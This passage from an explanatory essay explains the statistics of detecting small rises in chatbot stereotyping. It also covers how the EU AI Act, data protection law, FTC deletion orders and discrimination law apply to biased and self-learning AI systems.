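n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real change. The result is 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 prompts per version. With only 500 prompts per version, the developer would expect 10 stereotyped answers from the old version and 15 from the new one. Chance often produces a gap like that, so the test would detect the rise only about one time in six.

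The problem is much worse when the change affects a small group. Suppose a group comes up in 1% of prompts, and the share of answers about it that are stereotyped rises from 2% to 10% while nothing else changes.

| Prompts in the test | Old version | New version | Prompts needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, and the rise affects all of them | 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| All groups, but the rise affects only the small one | 2% | 2.08% | 490,000 |
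| Only the small group | 2% | 10% | 135 |

A developer who looks only at the average would almost certainly miss a fivefold increase that 135 well-chosen prompts could reveal. (The formula is rough for such small numbers, so a careful tester would use more.)

Testing every group separately makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. A stricter threshold solves this, but detecting a rise from 2% to 3% then takes more prompts, about 7,300 per group or 146,000 for each version. A model can write that many prompts and score the responses, if the developer trusts it to recognise a stereotype.

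Complaints during a limited release won't reveal a small rise in stereotyping. Suppose the new version gives a million answers a day, of which 1,000 concern the group. A rise from 2% to 3% means ten more stereotyped answers a day. If one in a hundred leads to a complaint, the developer gets one extra complaint every ten days. Staged release works well for catching a chatbot that starts praising Hitler. But the developer has to rely on tests designed for the purpose to catch a slightly larger deposit for Yusuf, the applicant in the earlier example.

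### What Article 15(4) requires

Under Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must prevent biased outputs from affecting the system's later inputs, or reduce that risk "as far as possible". They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15(4) as a rule about online learning, in which a model updates continuously, so a system that its developer retrains every few months might fall outside it. *Update Opacity* (2026) reads a related provision more broadly, to include periodic retraining as well as online learning. The broader reading makes more sense for Article 15(4) too, since the clause doesn't mention the speed of updates and a feedback loop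 can run just as well through monthly retraining.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Nolte and colleagues think that feedback loops in systems that don't update continuously could still breach the general duty of accuracy in Article 15(1). Article 10 also requires providers to examine their training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs (Deman, 2026, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*).

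Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks, including those by adversarial users who plant bad training data. Nolte and colleagues point out that systems must be "resilient" against attacks but "as resilient as possible" against unintentional faults, which is a stricter requirement. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own system than over attackers. A landlord's sincere prejudice would therefore seem to fall under the stricter rule, if the system were high-risk.

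### Whether ordinary chatbots count

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems usually don't apply to chatbots. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education and credit scoring. An ordinary chatbot has lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are talking to an AI. These lighter duties took effect in August 2026, according to *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

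The same chatbot can become high-risk if someone uses it for a listed purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the user then determines the system's intended purpose and may take on the legal duties of a provider. A company that has ChatGPT rank job applicants could therefore become responsible for a model whose training it can't inspect.

The 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, requires the original developer to help such a company with documents and technical access, unless the developer has clearly said its system is not for high-risk use. One sentence in the terms of service might be enough to deny the company that help. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in May 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) concludes from the draft's examples that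 the Commission intends to apply the category broadly.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes scoring someone's creditworthiness but not choosing a tenant, so Article 15(4) probably doesn't cover a landlord who simply asks a chatbot about Yusuf.

### When the duty begins

The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the 2026 regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to its preamble, the delay was due to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

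The Act also exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Self-learning systems could benefit from this exemption, because a hiring tool, for example, can become more prejudiced every month without any change to its design. It is unclear whether retraining alone could count as a significant design change.

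### What would count as compliance

A provider must assess a high-risk system before releasing it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" turns the system into a new one, which needs a new assessment. If every update counted as a substantial modification, continual learning would be impossible. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act therefore exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

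According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, searching for documents doesn't count as modifying a system if the provider foresaw and tested it. Updating the weights from users' data may count if the provider didn't foresee and test the updates. The hardest case to classify is a memory that gradually changes how a system behaves, as the landlord's saved notes did. The paper concludes that providers can't lawfully sell high-risk agents if they can't trace the agents' drift. It was written before the delay became law, so this conclusion won't apply until the new dates.

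Under the plan for a hiring tool, the provider might retrain the tool monthly on recruiters' decisions, and recruiters would judge a random tenth of applicants without seeing its advice. The decisions on that tenth would provide data that the tool hadn't directly influenced. The provider would test each version on matched CVs, reject any whose gap between groups exceeded a stated limit, and keep the records.

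*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* adds that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. It proposes reporting how often the whole training recipe produces a version that fails, though neither the AI Act nor the FDA explicitly calls for this.

Employers and developers still have work to do after release. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) uses the Act to draw up questions for them, including how monitoring results will trigger corrections and how users' feedback will be used in the evaluation.

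Nobody can yet say whether a rise from 2% to 3% would break the law. Deman criticises the phrase "as far as possible" as vague, and no court has interpreted it. Nolte and colleagues note that providers have to consider the state of the art and that the Act accepts some remaining risk. Until standards are agreed, a provider's best evidence of compliance is probably a limit that it set in advance and obeyed.

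### Measuring bias without exposing people

To check whether a system treats Muslim or gay users worse, a company has to know which users are Muslim or gay. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, because people have often used such records to persecute minorities.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Deman argues that providers still needed a separate legal basis in data protection law. The 2026 regulation replaced the paragraph with a new Article 4a, and the regulation's preamble says that the AI Act itself provides the legal basis.

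Article 4a sets strict conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. The company must limit access, may not pass the data on, must record why it needed them, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

The new article also extends the permission to other AI systems, including ordinary chatbots, if a bias is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. It specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. A chatbot company may now measure whether its feedback loop harms a minority, but the article states that companies have no obligation to look for bias. The EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026 for the permission to stay narrow, according to the National Law Review.

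Deman raises two problems with the old paragraph that also apply to the new one. A company could use bias correction as a cover for collecting sensitive data. And because bias monitoring never really ends, it is hard to say when a company has "corrected" a bias and must delete the data. The second problem is worse for a self-learning system, which can relearn a bias after the company corrects it.

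Developers can avoid the conflict in many release tests by using invented people. They don't need to know anyone's religion to compare a system's advice about Yusuf with its advice about Peter. But invented prompts can't show whether Muslim users stop using the system sooner, and Holmov and colleagues found that prompts with obvious cues may not represent real conversations. Asking volunteers from each group to share their chats and complaints would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the company used the data for nothing else.

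### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can sometimes force a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos, because it had misled users about how it handled those photos. In 2022 the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. European regulators may have a similar power, since the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that they could order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

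These orders apply when a company obtained its data unlawfully, regardless of what the model learned from them. If users agreed to training and then taught a chatbot to express contempt for Sikhs, the data would be lawful and such an order wouldn't apply. By contrast, South Korea's regulator fined the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda over privacy, but the company itself decided to discard the model.

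The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid dealt more directly with discrimination. Rite Aid's facial recognition wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and the FTC said this happened more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The settlement banned the chain for five years from using the technology for surveillance and required it to delete the images and any models derived from them.

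Deletion is thorough only if it also covers the model's successors. The Everalbum order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the photos. It is less clear whether such wording would cover a new model trained only on the old model's answers, which can pass on the old model's traits.

### A biased decision and a demeaning answer

Discrimination law concerns how people treat others, whether or not they used AI. Deman distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a group without good justification. Charging Yusuf more because his name sounds Muslim would be direct discrimination. Rejecting applicants who write in a dialect might be indirect discrimination if the job doesn't require standard English.

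Deman's main example is a self-learning system that the Dutch tax authorities introduced in 2013 to find fraud in childcare benefits. It gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and demanded large repayments, and some parents lost custody of their children. The families couldn't challenge the scores properly because they couldn't find out how the system worked.

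Legal protection depends on the group and the setting. EU law forbids ethnic discrimination in housing, but its rules on religion and sexual orientation cover only work. Many member states go further, and US federal law forbids most landlords to discriminate by religion. The landlord would normally be liable for charging the larger deposit, even if a chatbot suggested it. But Yusuf would first have to suspect discrimination, and he never saw the landlord's conversation with the chatbot. The AI Act's right to an explanation wouldn't help him, since it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems.

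A demeaning answer is much harder to challenge because nobody has lost a job or a flat. But in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer discriminated by saying publicly that it wouldn't hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even without an identifiable victim. In 2020 it held that a lawyer's remarks on the radio about not wanting to hire gay people could also be discrimination. A company's recruitment chatbot that told gay applicants they wouldn't fit in might be covered too. Abuse at work can also amount to harassment, and EU countries punish incitement to racial or religious hatred.

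The stereotyped wedding joke described earlier would probably break none of these rules. The law therefore deals with allocative harm far better than with representational harm, although representational harm can contribute to allocative harm if the joke's popularity shapes the next model.

### Too weak, too costly or a threat to speech?

Critics have a strong case that the duties are too weak. The clause on feedback loops doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, sets no numerical standard and won't apply before December 2027. Deman adds that the Act treats bias as a technical fault and leaves discrimination to other laws. That division is defensible, because those laws already apply and a product rule can't decide every individual case. But discrimination laws rely on complaints, and people rarely complain about bias they can't see.

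Others think the duties are too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the 2026 changes only bought time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for some high-risk systems. That cost might be a burden for a start-up, though hardly for a bank, and the estimate may not apply to a system that needs 146,000 test prompts per update. The amendment gives smaller companies simpler paperwork. Updating less often would be a better way to save money, since a hiring tool has little need to learn every five hours.

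The free-speech objection is that a government which penalises "biased" answers is deciding what people may read. A US executive order of December 2025 raised a related objection, that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination could force models to give false results. US law protects most offensive speech from the government, but courts haven't settled whether that protection covers chatbot output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as speech.

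The objection has little force against Article 15(4), which concerns systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit. Discrimination law has long forbidden employers to apply a generalisation about a group to an individual, even when it is accurate on average. The objection has more force against any future duty to remove stereotypes from ordinary conversation. Companies facing fines under a vague rule would probably block whole subjects, which could hurt users like the bullied Muslim whose religion Microsoft's Zo refused to discuss. Requiring chatbot companies to publish their test results for each group would avoid most of this danger, because they could still decide which answers their chatbots give.
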